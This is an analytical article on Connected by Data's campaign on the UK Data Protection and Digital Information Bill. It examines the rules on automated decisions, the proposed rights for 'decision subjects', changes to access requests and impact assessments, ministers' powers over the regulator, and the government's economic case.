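# Connected by Data's campaign on the UK Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, 2022–2024

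## What was the bill, and why did Connected by Data take it up?

The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill was the Conservative government's attempt to reform the data protection law that the United Kingdom had kept after leaving the European Union. Ministers introduced the bill in July 2022 and replaced it in March 2023 with a second version, which fell without becoming law when Parliament dissolved before the 2024 general election. Connected by Data, a small non-profit that wants communities to have a say in decisions about data, worked on the bill for most of that time. It briefed MPs and peers, drafted amendments and brought other campaigning groups together.

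The organisation wanted to keep much of what the bill would have removed. But it also thought existing law was based on a mistaken idea of what data protection is for, so its demands are hard to understand without some knowledge of that law.

### The law before the bill

The UK GDPR is the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that stayed in UK law after Brexit. The Data Protection Act 2018 supplements it and adds separate rules for the police and the intelligence services. Both apply to personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill Explanatory Notes*, 2023). They do not cover anonymous data. The data subject is the person the data is about. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and it has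 most of the legal duties. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is the regulator.

A controller needs one of six legal grounds, called lawful bases, for anything it does with personal data. Consent is the best known, and others include carrying out a contract or a public body's official tasks. The basis that matters most for the bill is "legitimate interests", which lets a controller process data without consent if the processing is necessary for a legitimate purpose and the individual's rights and interests do not outweigh the controller's own. The controller has to do that weighing itself. Stricter conditions apply to special category data, such as data about health, ethnicity or political opinions.

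Data subjects have the right to ask a controller for a copy of the data it holds about them. This is called a subject access request, and the controller normally has a month to reply. People often need this copy before they can use their other rights, since it is hard to correct or contest a record they have not seen. Before using data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk, a controller must also carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written account of what it plans, why the processing is necessary and how it will reduce the risks.

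Article 22 of the UK GDPR restricted decisions that a computer made alone and that had a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, such as refusing them a loan. A controller could make such a decision only if it was necessary for a contract with the person, if the law required or authorised it, or if the person had explicitly consented. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22, so "current law" here means the law of 2022 to 2024.

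### From consultation to second version

The government opened a ten-week consultation on 10 September 2021. In its statement to the UK Parliament, *Data: a new direction* (2021), it promised "a bold new data regime outside of the EU" and complained that it was still unclear how the existing rules applied to new technologies such as machine learning. John Whittingdale, the responsible minister at the time, later recalled as a backbencher that smaller firms in particular had complained about the GDPR's complexity and cost (*Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill Debate*, 2023).

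The government announced the bill in the 2022 Queen's Speech, its annual list of planned legislation, and introduced it on 18 July. MPs were due to debate its principles at second reading on 5 September, but the debate did not take place. Liz Truss had just won the Conservative leadership, and the government announced the same day that ministers wanted more time to consider the bill, according to *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse and Conway, 2023).

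In October 2022 Michelle Donelan, the cabinet minister in charge, promised "a truly bespoke, British system of data protection", and for a few months a much more radical bill seemed possible. The law firm Travers Smith wrote in *Data Protection and Digital Information (no. 2) Bill* that it had wondered for a time whether the UK GDPR was about to disappear. On 8 March 2023 the government withdrew the first version and introduced the "No. 2" bill, which kept the UK GDPR and which the firm judged a "modest uplift" on its predecessor.

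Donelan (2023) presented the new text as the product of "codesign", but her written statement first describes the partners as industry, business, privacy and consumer groups, and later as business leaders and industry experts. The changes fit the second description better. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No 2) Bill* (2023) lists simpler record-keeping for low-risk data, examples of legitimate interests (including direct marketing) and permission for businesses to keep using their existing arrangements for sending data abroad. It also lists one change that bears on individuals, a clarification of when safeguards apply to significant decisions based on profiling. Much of the rest of the bill was unchanged, and most objections to the first version still applied to the second.

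### The government's case

Ministers complained mainly that the existing law generated paperwork. It required every organisation to adopt a series of activities and controls, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology thought tended to encourage "box-ticking" rather than a more proactive approach. Donelan called it a "one-size-fits-all approach to data" and said the bill would ease the burden on small firms and researchers especially. Whittingdale traced the problem to the EU. He said British officials had expected the GDPR to benefit larger companies and impose substantial costs on smaller ones, and that the government had opposed parts of it before its adoption in 2016.

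Donelan also argued that the bill would support innovation. She said scientists were unsure what the rules on personal data allowed, and that the bill would give them clearer definitions and count commercial research as scientific research. She put the overall gain to the economy at £4.7 billion over ten years. She called all this a "post-Brexit opportunity", since the UK could not have rewritten the GDPR as a member state.

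Data adequacy limited that freedom. Adequacy is the European Commission's finding that a country protects data well enough for it to flow there freely from the EU, and the Commission could withdraw it if British law moved too far from the EU's. Ministers said they intended to keep it. Whittingdale pointed out that New Zealand had adequacy with laws quite unlike the GDPR. He thought it would be awkward rather than disastrous if Britain lost it, because companies could write standard data protection clauses into their contracts instead. John Edwards, the Information Commissioner and a former privacy commissioner of New Zealand, told MPs in May 2023 that he saw nothing in the bill to put adequacy at risk.

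Connected by Data disputed the government's economic case. In evidence to the same committee of MPs, its executive director, Jeni Tennison (2023), in *Data Protection and Digital Information (No.2) Bill*, cited an estimate that losing adequacy would cost between £1 billion and £1.6 billion, and wrote that this would outstrip any benefit to business. The government's own figure for the benefit, £4.7 billion, is about three times the top of that range, so her comparison works only if the official estimate was far too high. She argued that it was, citing independent analysis and noting that most small firms were already exempt from the most expensive duties. Her view of the legal risk was closer to Edwards's than her economic argument suggests. She granted that the changes might pose no immediate threat to adequacy, but worried more that it would come to depend on later trade deals and on how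 ministers used their new powers.

### What would have changed

When the bill reached the House of Lords in December 2023, it had 157 clauses on subjects as varied as cookie banners, nuisance calls, the registration of births and a digital map of underground pipes. The campaign concentrated on a small part of it.

| Subject and clause | Current law (2022–2024) | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions (Commons clause 11, Lords clause 14) | Significant decisions by computer alone permitted in three situations only | Permitted generally, with a right to be told, to contest the decision and to obtain human intervention; tighter limits where special category data is used |
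| Subject access requests (Commons 7, Lords 9) | Controller may refuse, or charge for, a "manifestly unfounded or excessive" request | Threshold becomes "vexatious or excessive" |
| Impact assessments (Commons 17, Lords 20) | Full assessment before high-risk uses, seeking data subjects' views where appropriate | Slimmer "assessment of high risk processing", with no provision for seeking those views |
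| Recognised legitimate interests (clause 5 in both) | Controller weighs its interest against the individual's | No weighing for purposes on a statutory list, which ministers can extend |
| Ministers' powers over the regulator (Commons 28 and 31, Lords 32 and 35) | No ministerial statement of priorities for the ICO | Ministers publish priorities to which the ICO must have regard; in the Commons version they can also refuse to approve its codes of practice |

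The provision on automated decision-making was clause 11 when the Commons committee examined the bill in May 2023 and clause 14 in the Lords, because the government had added new clauses in between. Briefings for MPs and briefings for peers therefore use different numbers for the same provision.

Recognised legitimate interests were a new idea. Under the existing rule, each controller weighs its own purpose against the interests of the people affected. The bill would have decided that balance in advance for a list of purposes that included crime prevention, safeguarding children, responding to emergencies and "democratic engagement", which covers political campaigning. A minister could have added to the list by regulations, but only after considering the effect on data subjects, especially children, and with the approval of both Houses. Public authorities could not have relied on the list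 in performing their own tasks, individuals would have kept their right to object, and no controller could have used this basis for a significant decision made by computer alone.

Ministers would have gained a similar power over automated decisions. They could have made regulations defining what counts as "meaningful human involvement" and which decisions are significant. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology justified this by saying that technology and public expectations change quickly. But the safeguards applied only to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so ministers could have changed how many people were protected by changing either definition.

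### A new organisation with an older complaint

Connected by Data was four months old when the first version of the bill appeared. It had started in March 2022 as a non-profit company with funding from the Shuttleworth Foundation, and it had three staff that September and seven by May 2023. Tennison had spent years helping to lead the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit that works on how organisations share and use data, and had co-chaired the data governance working group of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. She also held academic posts at Cambridge and Southampton.

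The organisation's first detailed response was a three-page briefing, *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (Tennison, 2022). It is dated 5 September 2022, the day ministers called off the debate.

Tennison's argument starts from how organisations use data. They usually pool many people's records, look for patterns, and use these to predict how somebody else will behave. Netflix recommendations work like this, and so do predictions about which prisoners will reoffend. How an organisation treats someone may therefore depend largely on data about strangers. But data protection law gives its rights to the individual whom the data describes, and treats the harm mainly as a loss of privacy. Tennison said, "The Bill frames data protection as being about privacy. It isn't." She made the same criticism of the GDPR and the Data Protection Act, which she thought also neglected data's role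 in equality, education and access to public services.

The written evidence of May 2023 restates this premise and credits it to a paper by the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*. Tennison's best-known example there is Ofqual, England's exams regulator, which used past exam results to grade current students during the pandemic. A student who asked Ofqual for a copy of their own data would have learned little about the reasons for their grade, because much of the explanation lay in earlier pupils' results.

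The 2022 briefing makes nineteen requests for amendment based on this premise. Eight would make organisations, ministers and the ICO consider the effects of data use on groups and on society. Six concern "decision subjects", Tennison's term for people affected by an automated decision, whether or not it used data about them. The remaining five are about trust, and include publishing risk assessments and letting unions or consumer bodies complain on people's behalf. To support these five, Tennison described a "crisis of trust" brought on by the Ofqual grades and a plan to collect GP records. She also quoted a survey in which 30% of people trusted the government to use data about them ethically and 5% trusted big technology companies to do so. The survey dates from 2019, before either episode, so it is decent evidence that trust was low but cannot show that those events lowered it.

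Only three of the nineteen requests are mainly attempts to stop or reverse something in the bill: the ones on "vexatious" requests, on consultation during risk assessments and on recognised legitimate interests. Tennison had a fallback for the last of these. If MPs would not remove the ministers' power, they should at least strike out the initial list until the government had consulted on it. Most of the other sixteen requests are for protections that the GDPR had never offered.

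Tennison agreed with ministers that Brexit was a chance to bring data law up to date, but she objected to the changes they proposed. *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, Connected by Data's page about the campaign, describes a "unique opportunity" to make the governance of data more democratic, partly because the parties would be writing their manifestos for the next election while the bill was before Parliament. Connected by Data's negotiating position was awkward because, unlike opponents who only want to block a bill and can ask for deletions, it was asking a government that wanted fewer duties on organisations to write new ones into its own legislation.

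## Who should have rights when a computer makes the decision?

Several campaigning groups opposed the bill because it would have let computers make many more significant decisions about people without human involvement. Connected by Data also objected that, where the bill did offer safeguards, it gave them to the wrong people.

### From prohibition to permission

Clause 11 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles. Article 22A defined a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and as significant if it had a legal effect, or one of similar weight, on a data subject. To judge whether human involvement had been meaningful, controllers had to consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

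Article 22B kept a prohibition for special category data. A computer could not make a significant decision alone, based even partly on such data, unless the person had explicitly consented, or the decision was in the substantial public interest and either the law or a contract called for it. The prohibition no longer applied to other personal data, and people had to rely on the safeguards in Article 22C. Woodhouse and Conway list four of these: notice of the decision, and the chance to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D let ministers change the definitions and vary the safeguards. Matching sections of the Data Protection Act would have applied to the police.

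A lender that wanted software to refuse loans would therefore no longer have needed a contract, a specific law or the applicant's explicit consent, and could have relied on its own legitimate interests instead. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, explained this to MPs on 10 May 2023. He said the bill turned "a sort of prohibition with exceptions" into permission with some safeguards, according to Hansard's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (First sitting)* (2023). The ICO has since described the similar provisions of the 2025 Act in almost the same terms, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026). According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), the decisions that the Act now permits by default include predictions of who will reoffend and most consumer credit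 predictions.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, wanted to extend the prohibition in Article 22B to all personal data because harmless-looking records can do a lot of damage. His example, in Hansard's *Grand Committee* (2024), was SyRI, a Dutch system that used data such as household water consumption to accuse people of benefit fraud. Viscount Camrose, the minister in the Lords, replied that the Article 22C safeguards were sufficient, and that uncertainty about the existing rules discouraged organisations from adopting the technology safely. He also said the reforms would not weaken any protections. That last claim is hard to accept, because people could contest a decision only after it was made, whereas Article 22 had ruled out many such decisions.

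### People who are affected but not in the data

All four safeguards belonged to data subjects. Tennison argued in her written evidence that this was a mistake because, as she had said in 2022, a decision about one person may depend on data about others. Her examples included an Amazon recruitment tool that filtered out applications from women. Drawing on Viljoen's relational theory of data, she added that organisations also use personal data to make decisions about whole populations without picking out any individual, such as how to plan bus routes or divide money between schools and libraries. She said these decisions often fall hardest on under-privileged groups.

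The term "decision subject" came from scholars of data governance. Tennison cited *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, an article by Reuben Binns of the University of Oxford.

She had put the argument to MPs in person on 10 May, alongside Birtwistle and Anna Thomas of the Institute for the Future of Work. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, asked whether Tennison meant people who see an advert because of a "lookalike audience", a Facebook tool that finds users who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. She said that could be a case, as could targeting someone because of their browser or rough location. She quickly moved on to energy tariffs and work, where an automated assessment might lead to someone's dismissal. Thomas supported her with research on workers who knew the rate they had to hit to keep their jobs but not which factors the system took into account. Thomas said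 individuals may be unable to detect effects on a group.

Carol Monaghan, the Scottish National Party's science spokesperson, worried that people notified of every automated decision might ignore the notices, as they ignore cookie banners. She did not much mind seeing paint adverts after looking up a paint colour. Tennison answered that the rights should apply only to decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect, as the bill already proposed. Her concern was who held them: "I am not comfortable that they are directed to the right people." Monaghan took this as a contrast between the subject and "the decision maker". Tennison said yes, although she had been contrasting decision subjects with data subjects, a distinction that was evidently difficult to explain in a half-hour session with three witnesses.

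### Four examples and a definition

The written evidence, dated 14 May, gave the detail Tennison had promised the committee. In one example, a profiling company uses health data from volunteers to build a model that predicts mental health conditions from social media posts and then estimates how much time people will take off work. A recruitment agency uses the model to reject candidates who are likely to be absent for long periods. The agency never directly handles health data about the candidates.

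In another example, a shopper sets their browser to refuse tracking cookies and hide their location. The shop knows from past sales that similarly anonymous visitors will pay more, so it automatically shows the shopper a higher price. In a third, an electricity company studies customers who have smart devices at home and uses the results to change the hours when it offers cheap electricity to everyone. Tennison also mentioned the routes of gritting lorries and police patrols, which affect residents and visitors whether or not anyone used data about them.

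Her amendments would have replaced "data subject" with "decision subject" throughout clause 11. She defined decision subjects as "living individuals for whom a decision is a significant decision". She also wanted to insert "(whether relating to the decision subject or otherwise)" after the references to special category data in Article 22B and personal data in Article 22C. With that change, the recruitment agency could have faced the stricter rules because of the volunteers' health data. Further amendments would have made the same changes to the rules for the police, required the ICO to consider decision subjects' interests and let decision subjects complain to controllers.

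The definition of "decision subject" was circular. A decision subject would have been someone for whom a decision was significant, but Article 22A defined a significant decision by its effect on a data subject, and "decision subject" would have replaced "data subject" there. Using "individual" in Article 22A instead would have easily fixed this.

Tennison accepted that the Equality Act, the Human Rights Act and consumer law already protected many of these people's interests. But she thought those laws did not cover how organisations use data in automated decisions, or give the people affected a right to know about such decisions, influence them and seek redress.

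### The committee debate

Stephanie Peacock, who led for Labour on the bill, took up the idea of decision subjects on 16 May. Her new clause 12 applied the term to any "identifiable individual" subject to automated decisions that rely on data. Amendment 78 and the 23 that followed it extended the rights in clause 11 to decision subjects. Tennison would have replaced data subjects with decision subjects, while Labour mostly proposed covering both.

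Hansard's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2023) shows how closely Peacock followed the campaign's material. She credited Connected by Data and used its examples of the recruiter, the shopper and the neighbourhood whose residents depend on a gritting or patrol route. She said the law should address "the impact of AI, rather than just its inputs".

Whittingdale, by now the minister responsible for the bill, replied that the government did not recognise the distinction. He said that decision subjects were a sub-group of data subjects, and that even if a decision did not use someone's data, "the fact that they are identifiable through the personal data that is held" made that person a data subject.

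Collins then asked whether someone an advertiser reached through a lookalike audience had the same rights as someone whose data the advertiser held. Whittingdale went much further than his opening argument and said that anyone affected by a decision based on another person's data was a data subject, "even if it does not personally apply to them". The law defines a data subject as the person the data is about, which doesn't include people who are only affected by someone else's data. If Whittingdale had been right, Tennison would already have had most of what she wanted.

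Peacock objected that her example concerned residents "who were not identifiable" and pressed amendment 78 to a vote. The committee rejected it by ten votes to seven. Two days later it rejected amendment 106, which would have required the ICO to have regard to decision subjects, by nine votes to six.

Monaghan used the same material later in the sitting, including the electricity tariff and Ofqual's grades. Her amendment 120 would have required controllers to tell people whenever a computer alone had made a significant decision about them. But it gave that right to "the data subject", so it would not have helped the people her speech was about. Whittingdale said that Article 22C already required controllers to provide this information, and Monaghan did not press the amendment.

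Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked Whittingdale whether someone could be a decision subject without being a data subject. He thought not, but added, "If such a situation does arise, obviously it will need to be considered."

### Testing the minister's reply

Whittingdale was right about the job candidates. The agency knows who they are and runs their social media posts through the model, so they are data subjects, and losing a job opportunity is probably significant enough for Article 22C to apply. Peacock was wrong to suggest that they would not be covered because they were decision subjects rather than data subjects.

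The candidates might have lacked only the stricter protection for special category data, and even that is unclear. The model produces a guess about each candidate's mental health, and Edwards had told the committee on 10 May that the ICO had fined a company for inferring people's health from their purchases. But *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), first published in 2019, finds it uncertain how far the special category rules apply when ordinary data such as a postcode stands in for something sensitive. Tennison's words "whether relating to the decision subject or otherwise" would have reduced the doubt. Hansard shows that none of Labour's amendments on decision subjects contained them, so the committee never voted on the change that would have helped the candidates most.

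The electricity customers are data subjects too, because the company has their names and accounts, but it is less clear that they would have had rights over the tariff. Article 22C covered decisions based on "personal data" without saying whose, so customers could have argued that data about the households with smart devices was enough. The company could have answered that a tariff for everybody was not a decision "in relation to" any one of them. Other members of a household, whose names the company may not know, would have had a weaker claim.

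The shopper may not be identifiable when the price appears, unless technical details such as an internet address are enough to single them out. Buyers usually give a name and address, but someone put off by the price may leave without the shop learning who they were. Whittingdale's opening argument does not cover that person. Tennison's amendments might not have either, because her version of Article 22C still required the decision to use somebody's personal data, and the shop's records in her example come from other anonymous visitors.

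Decisions about gritting and patrol routes are the clearest examples of decisions that affect people who are not data subjects. A council may hold no information about a visitor who skids on an untreated road. But it is doubtful whether choosing a route has a legal or similarly significant effect on any particular person, and Tennison had told Monaghan that she accepted that threshold.

The examples generally share this weakness. An organisation making a decision serious enough to count, such as whether to offer someone a job, usually knows whom the decision is about. When it does not know, the effect is often small or spread across many people. Birtwistle's evidence suggests a better example. He said that many biometric systems, which measure physical features such as a person's face, gait or tone of voice, "do not need to know who you are" to make a decision about you. If a door stayed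 locked because a camera misjudged someone's age or mood, the harm could be serious even though nobody had identified the person.

Rights for unidentified people are also hard to put into practice. A shop can display a notice beside a price, but a council cannot write to every driver who might use a road, and identifying them would mean collecting more data. Public consultation and published impact assessments suit such cases better, and Connected by Data asked for those too.

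Labour's wording made new clause 12 easier for Whittingdale to oppose. Two days before the debate, Tennison had supported the clause but recommended a broader definition than Labour's. Her definition used "living individuals", while the clause still used "identifiable individual". Whittingdale repeated Labour's phrase when he described the amendment, then argued that identifying a decision subject would turn them into a data subject. Peacock's answer about residents who could not be identified was good, but her own clause excluded them.

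Being identifiable does not by itself make someone a data subject, because somebody must also hold data about them. In practice, an organisation that can identify someone nearly always holds data about them. Without the word "identifiable", Whittingdale would have had to rely on his broader claim about people affected by other people's data, which the legal definition does not support.

### The Lords amendment and later guidance

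Clement-Jones revived the idea in the House of Lords, where clause 11 had become clause 14. His amendment 38 said that a data subject was an "identified or identifiable individual who is affected by a significant decision", whether or not that person's own data was directly present in the decision-making. It did not create a separate category. The amendment would have put something close to Whittingdale's assurance into law, but it kept the word that had limited Labour's version.

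Peers gave the amendment little attention on 25 March 2024. Clement-Jones had many other amendments in the same group and ran out of time before discussing it. Camrose said the existing term "data subject" already captured the amendment's intent, because it meant a person who could be identified directly or indirectly. Hansard does not record him addressing what should happen when a decision uses only other people's data.

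Legal scholars had noticed the same problem before the campaign began. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), another reissued article from 2019, says it is unclear whether the GDPR's duty to notify people covers decisions based on data about a large group they belong to. More recent work tends to treat the issue as beyond the reach of ordinary privacy rules. In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025), 11 of 13 experts agreed that penalising accurate predictions about people outside a dataset would require "a broader ethical framework". They were discussing how to measure privacy risks in synthetic data, not how to interpret British law, but their view fits Tennison's diagnosis better than Whittingdale's. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (2026) is closer still to Tennison's view, arguing that the central question is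 moving from who controls a dataset to who is affected by inferences from it and who can challenge the result.

The ICO has not resolved the point in its draft guidance on the 2025 Act, published for consultation in March 2026. Its *What is automated decision-making about people?* defines the practice as using "personal information to make a significant decision about someone" by solely automated means, but does not specify whose information it must be. Someone who lost out because of other people's data could try to rely on that omission, but would still have to show that the decision was "about" them.

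## What did it want for individual rights and public involvement?

Tennison's written evidence of May 2023 contained 28 numbered amendments, 12 of them about decision subjects. Another 14 would have made companies, ministers or the ICO take account of the public interest. The remaining two would have required organisations to consult people before high-risk uses of data and to publish their risk assessments. Tennison drafted no amendments on access requests, complaints by unions or the regulator's independence, but said she would support other people's amendments on them.

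### Access requests

The bill replaced "manifestly unfounded" with "vexatious" in the test for refusing or charging for a subject access request. In *Data Protection and Digital Information No. 2 Bill*, the technology trade association techUK (2023) took the new word to cover requests made in bad faith, including those meant to cause distress or to gather material before a lawsuit. Vivienne Artz, who chaired a financial services data committee, told MPs on 10 May that claims-management companies were bombarding firms with requests, and that people were using them as "a pre-litigation investigative tool on the cheap". If techUK was right, an employer might have been able to refuse a worker who wanted their file to decide whether to sue.

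Tennison told the same hearing that the law already protected organisations from abusive requests and that a stronger test would discourage people from making them. In 2022 she had wanted to scrap the test, but by May 2023 she was asking for limits on how organisations could use it to refuse or delay requests.

Edwards was confident his office could apply the new term, "vexatious". According to Hansard, he said it had a considerable body of case law behind it and that he had worked with it in New Zealand. He also thought fees would not stop people from getting their data. Artz supported the change but admitted that the meaning was "not immediately clear to me" and said she would look to Edwards for guidance. Edwards's answer was reasonable, but it did not address Tennison's worry about people who would give up before the ICO heard of them.

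She also told MPs that refusing these requests was where "most of the cost to business is being saved". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill Impact Assessment* (2023) gives these estimates of what businesses would save each year on compliance:

| Reform | Low (£m) | Central (£m) | High (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject access requests | 9.3 | 59.1 | 153.0 |
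| Record-keeping | 13.8 | 38.7 | 71.0 |
| Cookies and democratic engagement | 7.9 | 15.8 | 23.7 |
| Research, AI and legitimate interests | 2.3 | 15.8 | 47.9 |
| Total | 33.3 | 129.3 | 295.6 |

Access requests are the largest item in the central estimate, at about 46%, but they exceed half only in the high estimate. Tennison's claim fits the first version of the bill better. The Regulatory Policy Committee found that the savings to business from that version came mainly from measures such as the access request threshold, and ministers added most of the record-keeping savings only in March 2023.

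The £59.1 million is a rough guess. Officials estimated that 600,000 organisations spent £819 million a year answering requests. They assumed that a quarter of requests were speculative and that a quarter of those would take less time to answer, which gave a saving of 6.25%. That percentage of £819 million is about £51 million, so there must have been some further adjustment. The calculation removes the whole cost of one request in sixteen, as if organisations had refused to answer it, so Tennison's word "refusing" describes it better than the officials' explanation does. The officials acknowledged that they had no data for the assumption, and the Regulatory Policy Committee asked them to discuss how robust their cost estimates were.

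Artz expected few refusals, because anyone refused could complain to the ICO. She also said that most organisations did not charge, because processing a cheque cost more than the fee. If she was right, people would have lost little from the change, but businesses would have saved little too, so ministers could not predict few refusals and also promise large savings.

Clement-Jones later asked in the Lords whether the government expected its savings to come from diluting access requests. The ODI, Tennison's former organisation, argued that the benefit to small firms did not justify letting companies refuse requests. Tennison suggested that organisations publish their risk assessments, so that people would be less suspicious and make fewer requests. That might satisfy someone who wonders how a shop uses its customers' data, but it would not help an employee who needs to see their own file.

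### Consultation and publication

Article 35(9) of the UK GDPR required controllers to seek the views of data subjects or their representatives during an impact assessment, "where appropriate". Clause 17 of the bill deleted this requirement. Tennison wanted to restore it in a stronger form, so that a controller "shall seek the views of individuals likely to be affected by the intended processing" or of their representatives. She kept the existing exceptions for commercial interests, public interests and security.

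Dropping "Where appropriate" would have removed the doubt about when a controller had to consult. The other change, from data subjects to affected individuals, would have extended consultation to people about whom the controller held no data.

Tennison's best argument for consultation was that people who cannot easily refuse the use of their data had no other way to make their expectations heard. Employees may not feel free to refuse their employer, and people who depend on a public service often cannot opt out. She added that consultation could uncover harms that developers had overlooked and make a public backlash less likely. She listed reports from UNESCO, the Trades Union Congress and others that favoured public participation, but gave no example of an impact assessment that consultation had changed. Thomas told MPs that there was growing evidence that involving workers led to better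 results, though she had no time to go into it.

Bojana Bellamy, who led the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a data policy think tank, disagreed. She thought the GDPR was too prescriptive and that simpler assessments would make organisations more accountable in practice. Neil Ross of techUK said a less "tick-box" approach would let trade unions propose their own ideal of how a company should handle data. But unions could already do that, and without Article 35(9) a company would have had no duty to ask them.

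Tennison's amendment did not specify how many people a controller should consult, or how, so a short survey might have been enough. A company could also have cited its commercial interests to avoid consulting people about the most contentious projects.

Her next amendment required controllers to publish their assessments, with redactions for the same three reasons. The ICO already recommended this, but very few organisations did it. Tennison called publication "a small additional step", because the duty would apply only to organisations that had identified a high risk and decided to go ahead anyway. She did not consider whether organisations would write less candid assessments if they knew the public would read them. In her 2022 briefing, she had also asked for organisations, particularly public authorities, to publish their legitimate interest assessments.

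### The public interest

The most important of the fourteen public interest amendments would have added the public interest to both sides of the balancing test for legitimate interests. A controller could have cited a benefit to society to justify using data, but would have had to stop if the harm to society was too great, even if no individual data subject was seriously affected.

The ICO's guidance already accepted "wider societal benefits" as a legitimate interest, so the first part of this would mostly have confirmed existing practice. The second part was new. For example, a company might analyse its customers' records and use the results to withdraw from poorer neighbourhoods. The analysis might barely affect those customers, so the company could pass the existing test. Tennison's wording would also have required it to consider the effect on those neighbourhoods.

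But the company would still have done the weighing, and her amendment did not define the public interest. When Collins asked Edwards how he tested a claim of legitimate interest, Edwards said his office asked whether the individual could reasonably have expected the use. That question is not much help in judging harm to a neighbourhood, so the ICO would have needed another test.

Tennison proposed similar additions to the rules on reusing data for new purposes, on keeping records and on "smart data" schemes, which let customers have their data passed to other firms, as in open banking. Her proposals would also have required impact assessments to cover "risks and benefits to the public interest, including impacts on equality", and required organisations to carry out an assessment even when the only high risk was to the public interest. In her proposal on record-keeping, she gave environmental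 damage and loss of trust in democratic institutions as examples of such risks.

Edwards had told the committee that Parliament could perhaps provide clearer criteria for "high risk", since some of the bill's duties depended on that term. Tennison's additions would have made it harder to apply, although she also wanted the ICO to publish examples of processing that endangered the public interest.

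### Complaints without a named victim

Labour's new clause 10 would have let organisations complain about the misuse of data on behalf of data subjects in general, without finding a person who wanted to bring a claim. Section 190 of the Data Protection Act already gave ministers the power to allow this, and the clause would have required them to use it. Tennison supported it because the bill left individuals to defend their own rights against governments and large companies. She had unions and consumer bodies in mind. A union, for example, could have complained about monitoring software without a named worker having to challenge their employer.

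The clause covered only data subjects, but she wanted it to include decision subjects too. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, for Labour, and Clement-Jones revived it in the Lords as amendment 154, which would have given ministers three months from the bill's passage to act (*Fifth Marshalled List of Amendments*, 2024).

Edwards had instead told MPs that the digital world was too complex to leave high standards to citizens alone, and that the ICO should act as their proxy. But his deputy, Paul Arnold, had said minutes earlier that having to investigate every complaint made it harder to put resources where they were most needed. The bill would have let the ICO turn more complaints away. A single complaint from a union might have spared the ICO hundreds of individual ones, or it might have raised problems that nobody would otherwise have reported. Either way, the case for letting outside bodies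 complain was stronger if the ICO was going to investigate less.

### Ministers' powers

Tennison softened her position on recognised legitimate interests, the purposes for which controllers would no longer have to weigh their interests against the individual's. In 2022 she wanted to remove ministers' power to create them. The priority amendments of 2023 would have kept the power but made ministers consider decision subjects and the public interest before using it. Elsewhere in the evidence she still objected to the lack of consultation on the initial list and to ministers' ability to add to it "without scrutiny". "Without scrutiny" was too strong, because both Houses would have had to approve any addition, though they could not have amended the regulations.

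techUK argued that the list would spare organisations "lengthy legal assessments" when doing plainly useful work, such as detecting economic crime. Its main example was Visa, whose systems had prevented an estimated $25 billion of fraud in 2019. But the GDPR was already in force then, so the example does not show that the balancing test was hindering fraud prevention. Edwards himself said there was an argument that the bill let businesses do nothing new, although he thought it sensible for Parliament to remove doubt. The impact assessment put the saving from all the changes to legitimate interests at £4.5 million a year, a very small return for removing a safeguard. Clement-Jones, in his foreword to the Social Market Foundation's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2024), called the loss of the balancing test a step back.

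Connected by Data also wanted to protect the ICO's independence from ministers' new powers over its priorities and codes of practice. Peacock asked whether a minister who vetoed a code about the government's own use of data would be "marking their own homework". Edwards thought not, saying that the minister would have to publish reasons and that the ICO could still investigate the government and find it in breach. He saw the powers as a way of holding accountable a regulator that was, in effect, making law.

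Edwards was not neutral, because his office had spent months negotiating the text with officials and he was pleased with the changes it had won. The government later made a partial concession to the critics. DSIT's *Overview of the Expected Impact of Changes* (2023) records an amendment under which the ICO would have had to consider a minister's comments on a code but would no longer have had to change it.

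Businesses also worried about ministers' discretion. The trade body techUK welcomed most of the powers because they would let the law keep up with technology, but it wanted ministers to consult browser companies and publishers before changing the rules on cookie consent, and to show that the benefits of any smart data scheme outweighed its costs. Connected by Data also asked for more consultation, but with different people.

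### Adequacy and the economic case

Tennison's estimate that losing data adequacy would cost £1 billion to £1.6 billion came from *The Cost of Data Inadequacy*, a report by the New Economics Foundation, a think tank, and UCL's European Institute. The law firm Mishcon de Reya explained in *Jon Baines contributes to new report, 'The Cost of Data Inadequacy'* (2020) that the figure was the total extra cost to British firms of compliance measures such as standard contractual clauses. Research Live's *Report assesses economic impact of post-Brexit data compliance* says the researchers modelled what would happen if the UK had no adequacy decision when the Brexit transition ended in December 2020. Their research predates the bill and so did not assess its effects.

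The UK government's estimate of the bill's benefits rose from £4.7 billion in March 2023 to about £10.6 billion over ten years, the figure it gave in an information sheet for peers. DSIT's overview shows that about £4.0 billion of the increase came from adding the map of underground pipes and cables, and £1.9 billion from giving the Department for Work and Pensions access to bank data to detect benefit fraud. Neither was related to lighter data protection duties for business. Even the original £4.7 billion came mainly from digital identity checks, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee.

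The fairest comparison is therefore with the compliance savings of £129.3 million a year, or about £1.3 billion over a decade before discounting, which is in the middle of the range Tennison cited. Her claim that the cost of losing adequacy would exceed "any business benefit" was too strong, because the government expected businesses to gain £2.2 billion overall. But she was right that the parts of the bill she opposed were worth far less than the headline figure.

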